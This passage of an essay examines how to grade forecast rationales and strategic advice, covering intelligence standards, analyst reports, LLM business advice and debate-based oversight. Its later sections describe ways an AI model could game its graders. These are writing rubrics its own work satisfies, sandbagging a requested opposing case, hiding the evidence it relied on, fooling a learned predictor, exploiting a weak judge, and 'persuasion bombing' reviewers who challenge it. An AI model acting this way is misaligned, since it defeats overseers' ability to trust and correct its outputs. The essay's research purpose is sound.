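How a rubric is fitted also matters. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) proposes training a rubric writer on several attempts at the same task, with a penalty whenever a more successful attempt fails to outscore a less successful one by a set margin. That makes sense for tasks where success is clear, but it would go wrong on single forecasts. An overconfident forecaster can beat a better one on most single questions, as the rival who said 90% did whenever the bank cut, so a rubric fitted to those wins would favor the overconfident rationale. Karvetski and colleagues avoid this by fitting their weights to the size of the difference in Brier scores,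 so the overconfident forecaster's rare but large losses count in full.

The same proposal addresses a second danger. If one model both writes the rubric and does the work, and earns the same reward for both, it can learn to write rubrics that its own work satisfies, which raises scores without improving quality. The proposed remedy is to train the rubric writer on verified results instead. A rubric that is never updated has a related weakness, because its weights were fitted to forecasters who weren't trying to satisfy it. After a model has trained on the rubric, its developers would need new outcomes to check whether high scores still go with accurate forecasts.

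## What changes when the advice is strategic and may never be scored?

No single outcome shows whether a strategic recommendation was right, so graders lose most of the evidence that could correct them. They can still check some of the forecasts behind the recommendation. Researchers have scored such forecasts in intelligence reports and stockbrokers' research, and have measured how businesses performed after taking a language model's advice.

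### What a recommendation adds to a forecast

Suppose an adviser tells the central bank to cut its rate in June. The adviser thinks that a cut would make high inflation more likely next year and high unemployment less likely (all the numbers are invented):

| | If the bank cuts | If the bank holds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that inflation is above 3% next June | 30% | 20% |
| Chance that unemployment is above 5% next June | 20% | 35% |

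To choose between the two options, the bank needs both these four forecasts and a judgement of how bad each problem is. If the committee assigns high inflation and high unemployment a loss of 1 each, the expected loss is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 with a cut and 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55 without one, so the bank should cut. If the committee thinks high inflation is twice as bad, the expected losses are 0.80 and 0.75, and the bank should hold. Two advisers can therefore agree on every forecast and give opposite advice.

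The benefit of a cut is the difference between the two columns, but the bank will observe outcomes for only one of them. Suppose the bank cuts, but the true chance of high unemployment without a cut was 20%, not 35%. The cut then didn't lower the chance of high unemployment and raised the chance of high inflation, yet the adviser's forecasts of what would follow a cut were exactly right. If high unemployment and high inflation are weighted equally, any figure below 30% for the chance of high unemployment without a cut reverses the recommendation. Meetings at which the bank held its rate are only a rough guide to what would have happened without a cut, because the bank tends to hold when the economy looks stronger.

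Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. If an adviser gives a 60% chance of a recession and the central bank cuts rates in time to prevent it, the adviser gets a Brier score of 0.36 for a warning that worked. Making the forecast conditional ("60% if the bank holds rates") is fairer to the adviser. But if the bank then cuts rates, the condition isn't met and nobody can score the forecast.

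Even so, much of the case for a cut can be checked:

| Claim | When someone can check it |
|---|---|
| Inflation has fallen five months running | Today |
| There is a 60% chance that inflation drops below 3% by May | May, before the decision |
| If the bank cuts, there is an 80% chance that mortgage rates fall within three months | September, if the bank cuts |
| If the bank cuts, the chances of high inflation and high unemployment are 30% and 20% | Next June, if the bank cuts |
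| If the bank holds, they are 20% and 35% | Next June, if the bank holds |
| High inflation is no worse than high unemployment | Never, because it is a value judgment |

An adviser who does well on the checkable claims over many recommendations deserves some trust on the others. It is hard to say how much, since someone can be good at predicting mortgage rates and still be wrong about how a cut affects employment.

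### Grading intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies try to keep values out of their reports. Intelligence Community Directive 203 bars analysts from letting a preference for a particular policy influence their judgments, so they supply forecasts and explanations and leave the decision to officials. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, first issued the directive in 2007, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons.

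ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out nine "tradecraft" standards. Among other things, a report should describe how good its sources are, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier reports. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words. For example, "likely" means 55–80% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Every agency has to evaluate its reports against the standards, so they are an outcome-blind rubric in regular official use.

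One of the nine standards asks for accurate judgments, but evaluators have to grade reports before the outcomes are known, so the possible marks are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". A report can therefore get the top mark for a clear, unhedged judgment that turns out to be wrong. The standard is still useful because nobody can score a vague judgment later.

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018) that good marks can indicate accurate analysis only if graders apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. They tested the first two conditions by having postgraduate students with no background in intelligence grade reports on invented intelligence problems. They measured consistency on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

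Without training, consistency was only .29. The students' marks also correlated only .29 with those of experienced evaluators, who belonged to the project that had produced the reports. A second group of students first practised in groups of two or three by agreeing on marks for one report. Their consistency was .61, and their marks were closer to the experienced evaluators'. However, the .61 comes from ten reports, and the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to .89.

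The researchers had also picked reports for the second experiment because the first group had disagreed about them most, so some improvement was likely by chance. Chance probably explains little of the improvement, because the average gap between two graders on these reports had been 5.6 points, close to the 5.4 for all the reports, and it fell to 4.1 after the training.

In a larger follow-up, fifteen trained graders each marked 64 reports. Consistency was .37 for a single grader, .61 for the average of three graders and .90 for the average of all fifteen. One grader complained that a report could score very well without answering the question. In official use, two raters agree on a score and a third checks it, according to *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019). This should be more reliable than using one rater.

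Marcoci and colleagues left the link between good reasoning and accuracy for a later study. They quote Thomas Fingar, who supervised the development of the standards, as saying that data on thousands of reports showed analysis was improving, and they ask in what sense it improved. Scores on the rating scale aren't enough to tell, because analysts may simply have learned what the evaluators look for.

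According to National Intelligence University (2024), supporters and many critics of the standards agree that the standards improve on what came before by raising "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". If so, the standards may work much like the markers in the forecasting tournament, which were more useful for identifying bad forecasts than for choosing among good ones.

### Reports against a prediction market

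Researchers can measure the accuracy of a written report if someone first turns its words into probabilities. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) did this for 41 well-regarded US intelligence reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Each report gave the agreed view of experts from several agencies.

Stastny and Lehner drew 99 forecasts from the reports. To illustrate the method, they invented a passage that says a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence" and that one group might confront another's militia. The matching question asks whether fighting between the two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week before a certain date. For each event, between one and four of five experienced analysts read the report and estimated the probability it implied. Meanwhile, staff at the intelligence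 agencies bet on the same questions in an internal prediction market, using points instead of money.

The readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, their probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more. Someone might admire the reasoning in such a report without being able to say which forecast it supports.

The market was more accurate. Its probabilities differed from the outcome by 0.302 on average, compared with 0.416 for those from the reports. The reports mostly erred by making events sound too likely. Of 24 events they gave about a 60–80% chance, only eight happened, and of 22 they gave about a 40–60% chance, only two did.

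From these groupings, I estimate that the reports implied an average chance of about 43% and the market about 35%, though only about 18% of the events happened. Answering 0% every time would have beaten both, with an average distance of about 0.18, because this measure rewards extreme answers when most events don't happen. But Stastny and Lehner got substantively the same results with the Brier score, which doesn't have this flaw.

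The narrow wording of the questions doesn't seem to explain the market's lead. Stastny and Lehner kept 28 questions close to the reports' own vague wording, and the market's lead on those was slightly larger. Fresher news explains only a little of the lead. When readers adjusted a report's forecast for recent events, the average distance fell from 0.416 to 0.394.

A published critique argued that the study had measured the five readers rather than the reports. Each reader had made a personal forecast before opening the report, and these forecasts correlated at .52 with the probabilities the readers then found in the reports. The personal forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's. A reply pointed out that two forecasts of the same event should correlate even if the reader is unbiased, and estimated that the readers' own opinions accounted for only about 12% of the variation. It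 also argued that a report's accuracy depends on what readers take from it. That is a fair standard for judging a report's usefulness to an official, but it doesn't distinguish a bad forecast from a good one described badly.

The reports did persuade readers. When readers changed their personal forecasts after reading, they moved towards the report's forecast in 153 of 190 cases. Those changes made 72 forecasts more accurate and 81 less accurate, so following the report's conclusion didn't help. In the other 37 cases, readers moved away from the report's forecast, and 32 of those changes made their forecasts more accurate.

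Stastny and Lehner conclude that readers must have learned something from the analysis that the analysts who wrote it had missed. If so, readers could use written reasons to correct a bad conclusion. But the result may have another explanation. About 82% of the events never happened, so a reader who lowered a forecast for any reason would usually have improved it. Stastny and Lehner don't report whether most of the 37 changes were downward. If they were, the 86% success rate is not much better than the 82% expected from lowering forecasts indiscriminately. Readers had also been thinking about recent events before giving their final forecasts, which may have helped them.

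### Stock analysts and their price targets

Investors usually find out sooner than governments whether advice was good. A stock analyst's report typically contains an earnings forecast, a recommendation such as "buy" or "hold", a 12-month price target and a written justification. Asquith, Mikhail and Au (2003), in *Information Content of Equity Analyst Reports*, hand-coded 1,126 such reports from 1997 to 1999 by 56 leading analysts at 11 investment banks.

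The stronger the written arguments, the more the share price moved when the report came out. Changes in the earnings forecast and the recommendation mattered less once the arguments were taken into account, and in some models they didn't matter at all. About half of the reports appeared at the same time as other company news. For these, only the strength of the arguments and the change in the price target were clearly related to the market's reaction, which suggests that investors were using the analysts to interpret the news.

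The price targets had a mixed record. Asquith and colleagues counted a target as accurate if the share price reached it at any time in the following year, and about 54% passed. That is a lenient test. A share whose price moved at random, with no expected gain and an annual volatility of 30%, would touch a target 20% above its starting price about half the time but end the year above it only about 22% of the time. In a larger study published in 2013, Mark Bradshaw, Lawrence Brown and Kelly Huang found that share prices reached 64% of targets at some point during the year but were at or above only 38% of them at the end.

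Asquith and colleagues show that strong arguments move investors, but they don't compare argument strength with accuracy in their main findings, so the study doesn't show that investors should follow those arguments. They do report that the more optimistic targets were less likely to come true, and that the method an analyst used to value the company was unrelated to both accuracy and the market's reaction.

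A move in the share price doesn't show whether investors were informed or merely persuaded, because they should react to a strong argument if it tells them something true. In a later study, published in 2014, Allen Huang, Amy Zang and Rong Zheng examined more than 360,000 analyst reports and found that the text helped predict the company's earnings growth over the next five years, which suggests that it contains real information. They also found that investors responded more to concise, assertive text, whereas raters in the ACE tournament had preferred long rationales.

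A persuasive report can also help its price target come true, because investors who believe the argument may buy and push the price towards the target. Under the lenient test, the price only has to reach the target once. In the central bank adviser's case, by contrast, a convincing warning of recession could prevent the recession, making the forecast wrong.

Stock analysts also have incentives for optimism that readers can't detect from their arguments. Asquith and colleagues note that analysts rarely tell investors to sell. One common explanation is that analysts' pay depends partly on fees their bank earns from the companies they cover, or on trading that their recommendations generate. Investors seem to take some account of this, because share prices fell further after a downgrade when the analyst's bank had a relationship with the company.

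### Business advice from language models

The best field evidence on AI advice comes from small businesses in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 entrepreneurs access to a business assistant that used GPT-4. They then measured revenues and profits, so the result didn't depend on whether the advice sounded good.

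The advice had no clear effect on average, but businesses that had been doing well before the experiment improved by just over 15%, while those that had been doing badly ended up about 8% worse. If the two groups were equally large, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which is hard to detect in the sales figures of a few hundred small firms. Subgroup results are generally less certain than whole-sample results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

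Otis and colleagues found that the two groups of owners had asked similar questions and received similar advice. Their results differed because they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. A grader who read only the advice could not have predicted this, because much the same text helped some owners and may have harmed others. The quality of a recommendation depends partly on who receives it, whereas a forecast of a 70% chance of a rate cut is equally accurate for every reader.

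In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business case that had a right answer but that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. The consultants had to combine financial figures with interview notes and advise a company's chief executive. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Yet graders gave the GPT-4 users' written recommendations higher marks on average.

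The consultants could have protected themselves by questioning the model, but this can also prompt more persuasion. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied consultants from the same firm who used GPT-4 on a business problem. When some of them checked its facts, pointed out problems or disagreed with its conclusions, the model often responded with apologies, extra analysis or a new defence of its recommendation. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

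Their finding undermines the common safeguard of having a professional review the model's work, because a reviewer who asks for better reasons may get more convincing reasons for the same mistake. However, a good adviser who is right will also respond to a challenge with more evidence, so a longer defence doesn't by itself show that the advice is wrong. The consultants needed some way to distinguish the two cases, such as going back to the interview notes. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

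### Is AI advice on strategy especially exposed?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, raised a version of this worry in a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could safely take over research on making AI systems behave as people intend (AI alignment). Some of that research produces experimental results that evaluators can check. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual work, such as deciding whether an argument for a system's safety holds up. Evaluators have few experiments or proofs for checking such work, so they depend much more on whether the argument seems right to them.

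If developers train a system on those evaluations, it may learn to produce arguments that seem right. A system deliberately trying to mislead its evaluators would also have more room to do so here than in work with a measurable result. Carlsmith still argues that safe automation has a real chance of working, partly because progress on the research that is easier to check could help people evaluate the rest.

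His argument was about research, but it applies at least as well to strategy and governance. Suppose a government asks a language model whether companies should need a licence to train the most powerful AI systems. The consequences may take a decade to appear, and the government can't try both policies on the same country. The answer also depends on how the government values innovation, safety and national power. Developers can hardly train a model on outcomes for such questions, so they have to rely on people's opinions of the advice, or another model's.

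Two further problems are specific to AI advisers. If ten governments each consult a different expert, some of the experts' mistakes will cancel out, but if all ten consult the same model, they may all make the same mistake. The company that built the model may also be subject to the rules the model is advising on. This can matter even if nobody intends any bias, because the company chooses the graders and writes their instructions, and it may be slow to notice a slant that favors it.

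One reply is that people have always had to judge such advice and have found partial ways to check it. A minister can ask a rival department to attack a proposal, have economists check the figures, look at what happened in other countries and remember which advisers were wrong last time. Many big decisions also depend on smaller questions that can be answered sooner. The licensing decision, for example, depends on how many companies would need a licence, how long each application would take and whether developers would move abroad. A government could get forecasts on all three and score them within a few years of passing the law.

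Strategic advice can be partly checked, but the checks lose much of their value if the adviser can keep rewriting until the advice passes. As an invented example, suppose a minister's staff review 100 policy memos, half of them sound, and reject 60% of the unsound ones and 5% of the sound ones. Then 47.5 sound and 20 unsound memos pass, so about 70% of those that reach the minister are sound. If a model instead revises every rejected memo until it passes, without changing the recommendation, all 100 reach the minister and only half are sound.

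Human advisers also rewrite their memos, but they have less time to do it, and a bad reputation can last for years. A model can produce a hundred versions in an afternoon, and training can teach it what reviewers tend to accept before it writes the first one. This weakens any check that a memo can pass by being better written. It has much less effect on checking a forecast of May's inflation against the actual rate, because rewriting the memo doesn't change that rate.

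## How can a rationale be tested without relying on how convincing it is?

Evaluators can check a rationale against things that better writing can't change, such as the forecaster's past results or how the forecast changes when the evidence does. They can also ask for an argument for the opposite conclusion and see whether the original still looks better. No single check covers both accuracy and faithfulness, so the choice depends on whether an inaccurate or an unfaithful rationale would do more harm.

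### Track records, and what to do without one

Past accuracy is the best guide to a forecaster's future accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues tested several indicators by using each ACE season to predict the next, for 990 forecasters in all. The table gives the average correlations. (For updates, smaller ones went with better accuracy, and the table shows only the size of the correlation.)

| Indicator | Correlation with a forecaster's accuracy | Correlation with a single forecast's accuracy |
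|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | .70 | .13 |
| Average size of updates | .57 | .13 |
| Explanation quality markers | .55 | .16 |
| Forecasts per question | .52 | .09 |
| Word count | .30 | .03 |

The markers even had an advantage in the first column, because they came from rationales written during the season being predicted, while past accuracy came from the year before. But the .70 reflects more than lasting skill. The researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of the season's questions that person answered, so people who stayed active helped raise the correlation. Joining the superforecaster teams probably also helped the best performers stay ahead.

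A forecaster's record takes time to build. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used a later IARPA tournament to study how soon past performance predicts accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. It was the better predictor once 20 questions had resolved, but the performance data included how active people were. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts someone had made predicted their later accuracy better than the accuracy of those forecasts did. By a stricter measure, which penalises a statistical model for extra variables, performance data weren't clearly worth including until 60 questions had resolved.

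A language model can answer hundreds of questions at once, so it can build a track record much faster than a person, but only on questions that resolve soon. If its developers change the model or its search tool, nobody knows how far the old record applies. A good record also doesn't show that the written reasons are sound. Tomas could build an excellent record by copying the futures market every time and adding a sentence about good news before the summer as his reason.

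The markers are useful when a writer has no track record, because they need only one rationale, which people usually write anyway. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that scoring a rationale with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, would cost less than two cents. An organisation with 300 memos from unknown writers could score them all for about $5, set aside the lowest-scoring ones and focus on the rest.

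The markers were again poor at picking out the best forecasts. For each question, the researchers kept only the ten or twenty of the first thirty forecasts whose rationales scored highest. This did little to improve the crowd's forecast, especially when they combined the forecasts by taking the median, which already gives little influence to extreme forecasts. Choosing people by their past accuracy, or by their average marker score over many rationales, worked better.

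### Asking for the opposite forecast

An evaluator can test whether a grade means anything by asking the same system to defend a different number. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance of a rate cut and writes a rationale for it. The evaluator gives it the same articles again and asks for the best rationale it can write for 20%, at the same length. Two graders then mark both texts out of 5 (all the numbers in this example are invented):

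| Grader | Case for 70% | Case for 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the rationale | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Also checks it against the articles | 3.9 | 2.6 |

The system could have earned almost the same mark for a forecast of 20%, so the first grader's 4.1 is no reason to prefer 70% to 20%. The reader may still trust the system's decision to say 70%, but only for some other reason, such as the system's record.

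A high mark is informative only if rationales for better forecasts receive it more often than rationales for worse ones. Suppose a reader thinks forecasts of 20% and 70% are equally likely to be the better one, then sees that a grader gave the rationale for one of them a mark of 4 or more. If the grader gives such marks to 60% of rationales for better forecasts and 60% of those for worse ones, the reader should still think the two forecasts equally likely to be better. If the grader gave them to only 20% of rationales for worse forecasts, the chance that the highly marked forecast is the better one would rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

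A grader that gives two different forecasts equal grades on one question may still be useful. If the true chance of a cut is 45%, forecasts of 20% and 70% are equally far from it and have the same expected Brier score (0.31), so a perfect grader would also grade them equally. The evaluator therefore needs many questions, preferably ones that resolved after the model's training data ended, and can count how often the forecast with the better Brier score got the higher grade.

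Luck limits how high that count can go. Suppose 70% is exactly right on half of the questions and 20% on the other half. A perfect grader would always favour the right forecast, but that forecast would get the better Brier score only 70% of the time on the first half and 80% on the second, or 75% overall. A guessing grader would get 50%. With 200 questions, a result of 52% is indistinguishable from guessing, while 62% is clearly better.

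The test needs only one more rationale and one more grade per question. It also works for advice that nobody will ever score, because an evaluator can ask for the best case for either holding or cutting the rate. But it tests the grader more than the rationale, and it can't show whether a forecast of 70% is right or where the number came from.

Unequal grades are also ambiguous, because the system may be bad at arguing for a position it wouldn't choose. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged answers to questions about a story after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. They were right 80% of the time with an AI adviser and 74% with a human one, partly because the AI was much less convincing when it argued for the wrong answer.

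*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. If newer systems are better advocates, graders who read only the text should find it harder to tell which of two opposing cases is right. An evaluator who suspects a system of deliberately writing a weak opposing case can have a different model write it.

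### Changing the evidence

An evaluator can apply the counterfactual test to a single rationale by changing first the evidence it names and then the evidence it doesn't. Suppose a language model writes Farid's rationale, which cites falling inflation and rising unemployment, from a briefing that also includes the futures price. The evaluator edits one fact at a time and runs each version ten times (invented numbers again):

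| Change to the briefing | Named in the rationale? | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% |
| Unemployment is flat instead of up half a point | Yes | 78% |
| Inflation has risen for two months | Yes | 77% |
| The futures price implies a 55% chance, not 80% | No | 58% |

If the forecast varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 points, two ten-run averages must differ by about 9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The first two changes made no clear difference, but the third did. The model apparently relied on the futures market but left it out of its rationale.

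The check takes forty runs here, and more for a longer briefing. It can wrongly suggest that a named fact didn't matter if that fact also appears elsewhere in the briefing. It can also miss the rationale's omission of the futures price if the evaluator never thinks to change that price.

An evaluator can't rerun a person, but they can ask Farid in March what he would say if unemployment came in flat, write down his answer, and check in April whether he follows it.

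### Predicting which evidence mattered

Repeating every forecast dozens of times takes too much compute for routine use. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) instead trained a separate model to predict the check's result from a single run.

The researchers ran a reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, ten times on each prompt and ten times on each version with one part removed, so a prompt with eight removable parts took 90 runs. A part mattered if removing it made the original answer much less common. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these effects from the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

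The trained predictor's estimates had a rank correlation of .72 with the measured effects. In a second experiment, with the smaller Qwen3.5-2B as the model under study, the correlation was .65. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning without special training, had correlations of .42 and .52. The trained predictor used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power.

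It did well partly because it had learned what matters in a particular kind of task. When the researchers trained it on two of their three problem collections and tested it on the third, the correlations ranged from .37 to .65. They rose to between .64 and .85 after a little further training on the third.

The written reasoning added almost nothing to these predictions of which evidence mattered. When the predictor had only the prompt and the answer, its correlation fell from .723 to .714. Levy and colleagues write that removing the reasoning substantially hurt performance on both of their tasks, but their figures support this only for the other task, predicting whether the model would repeat its answer (.57 with the reasoning, .32 without).

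Nobody has yet shown that this works on forecasts. The researchers tested it on fact-checking, logic and school-style maths problems. They also kept only prompts on which the model gave the same answer in at least 70% of runs, which would exclude many forecasting questions. Their method starts from a copy of the model under study, so outsiders couldn't apply it directly to a commercial model whose parameters are secret. A company could use it on its own forecaster to flag rationales that leave out something important, and then do the full forty runs only on those.

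### Smaller forecasts that follow from the reasons

An evaluator can also ask the forecaster to turn the reasons into sub-forecasts, which are predictions that resolve before the main question. The FutureSearch system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds will halve by 2040, partly because the project's timetable left little room for trials and approval. If that reason matters, the system should be able to give the chance that a large trial starts by the end of 2028. The evaluator could score that answer more than a decade before the main question resolves.

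Sub-forecasts can expose a weak rationale even before they resolve, because the numbers have to fit together. In the small model of the central bank, a cut has a 90% chance if inflation drops below 3% by May and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Suppose Farid accepts those two figures but forecasts an 80% chance of a cut. He must then believe that the chance of the drop in inflation is

(0.80 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 83%

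If he puts it at only 60%, his reasons support 66%, and the other 14 points came from somewhere else.

In May, the evaluator can check whether inflation fell, which gives Farid's estimate a Brier score, and whether he then moves his forecast to about 90% or 30%, as his reasons imply. If he stays at 80% because the futures market hasn't moved, he probably never used those reasons. New information on other subjects could justify a different number, so he should have a chance to explain. But if he needs an explanation every time, his stated reasons are not much of a guide to his forecasts.

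Researchers don't seem to have tested how well sub-forecasts predict the quality of a larger judgment. The results from Himmelstein and colleagues give only a rough idea of how many sub-forecasts an adviser would need. An adviser who makes five per recommendation would reach 20 after four recommendations and 40 after eight. But five predictions about the same economy overlap, so they contain less information than five unrelated tournament questions.

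The main weakness is that forecasters can choose easy sub-forecasts. Farid could predict that inflation will stay above 1% and be right without any forecasting skill. Readers should therefore choose the sub-forecasts themselves, or let a critic do it, and compare the forecaster's scores with other forecasters' scores on the same questions. Even then, a good score on inflation doesn't show that Farid can predict how the committee will react.

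### Arguing against the rationale

Sub-forecasts only test the reasons that the forecaster gives. An opponent can bring up what the forecaster left out, such as the fact that Farid's nine earlier cases all come from periods of falling inflation. In a debate experiment, two people or models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

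Early results for debate were encouraging but uneven. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters, 10 percentage points more than with a single human adviser, but there was no gain with AI debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser, and that their confidence matched their accuracy better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 became better at judging claims about it after a debate and worse after hearing one adviser.

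The newest study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. The judges were several language models and, across five experiments, 507 people. Each judge chose between two statements before and after the arguments.

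| Experiment | Judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human speakers | People | 74% | 84% |
| The same, AI speakers | People | 80% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People with mainstream beliefs | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 79.0% |

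(Arrows show accuracy before and after the arguments.)

The gain for people in the Carro and colleagues experiment is statistically significant (p = .028) but less impressive than it looks. The debate group started at 41.3% and would have risen to about 50% if everyone in it had guessed again. The percentages imply that this group had 92 people and the single-adviser group had 80. With groups this small, chance could explain both why the debate group's final score of 57.6% was above 50% and why the two groups' final scores differed by nine points.

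Other results from the study make a real benefit more likely. In a separate group, accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, though this gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The group then discussed the question, which didn't improve accuracy further. When the researchers combined people's separate verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

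Debate helped some AI judges and harmed others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

### When an opponent helps

Single advisers may look bad in these experiments partly because researchers make them argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real adviser usually argues for the answer it believes. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested AI judges with advisers that chose which answer to argue for. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judges followed its choice less often, and they were slightly less accurate when that choice was right.

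An opponent is therefore most useful when the adviser is often wrong. In a hypothetical case, a judge who hears only the adviser accepts 95% of its answers, whether right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, the opponent raises the judge's accuracy from 59% to 70%. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the opponent lowers the judge's accuracy from 86% to 85%.

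*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made a fairer comparison. One model proposed its own answer to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers scored the judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepted every answer would do badly.

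Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. In the three pairs where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, where it tended to summarise the critic's claims instead. This explanation is based on only five pairs and could be wrong.

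A long exchange may be unnecessary. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first message gave the full benefit, and that later rebuttals changed few verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested "double consultancy", in which the judge reads arguments for both answers from advisers who never see each other's work. This closed most of the gap between debate and a single adviser. Double consultancy is close to the opposite-forecast test, so reading the best case for 20% before accepting a case for 70% may provide much of the benefit of a debate.

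None of these experiments involved forecasts, which are less suited to debate because their errors are harder to prove. A critic can prove that a program has a bug, but usually can't prove that a 70% forecast should be 45%. An opponent can still expose a made-up statistic or a selective history, because the judge can look those up. But when the two sides agree on the facts and disagree about what the committee will do, the judge again has to decide which side sounds better.

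### If the checks become rewards

Developers could turn most of these checks into training signals. Outcomes already serve as one, and so do rubrics, including those fitted to outcomes. The other checks would give a model new ways to score well without forecasting any better:

| Check | Possible reward | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite forecast | A higher grade for its own case than for the opposite one | Write a weak opposite case on purpose |
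| Changed evidence | The forecast moves with the evidence it names and not with the rest | Name everything in the briefing |
| Sub-forecasts | Good Brier scores | Choose easy predictions, or ones with little bearing on the main question |
| Debate | The judge's verdict | Find arguments that fool this judge |

Some of these tests are fairly simple to protect. Another model can be rewarded for writing a persuasive case for the opposite view, which turns the test into a debate. If readers choose the sub-forecasts, better writing can't improve the scores. The evidence check is harder to protect. Limiting how many facts a rationale may name would stop the model from listing everything, but the model could still learn to move its forecast by a few points whenever a named fact changes, whether or not the change justifies it.

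Using a learned predictor like Levy and colleagues' to supply the reward would take less compute but be riskier. The forecaster could learn to write text that misleads the predictor. The predictor is also less accurate on unfamiliar problems, which suggests it would get worse as the forecaster's writing changed. Developers would have to keep repeating the compute-heavy runs to retrain it.

Debate is the only one of the four that these studies have tried as a training signal. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained to win, while training single advisers brought no such improvement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with a weaker model as its judge. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when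 it had no opponent, but the judge remained reliable throughout training when it did. The model exploited a still weaker judge sooner, though an extra round of debate made up for this.

Debaters can learn to exploit the judge even when they face an opponent. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge had this effect, though it also made the debaters more accurate at maths.

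Developers can keep at least one check out of training so that the model doesn't learn to pass it. For example, they might reward a forecaster for its sub-forecasts but never for how it responds to changed evidence, then run the evidence check on a hundred questions before and after training. If the model's rationales earn higher grades but name fewer of the facts that change its forecasts, training has made them less faithful. The comparison remains useful only while developers don't use its scores to choose between versions of the model, because repeated selection would gradually turn the check into another reward.
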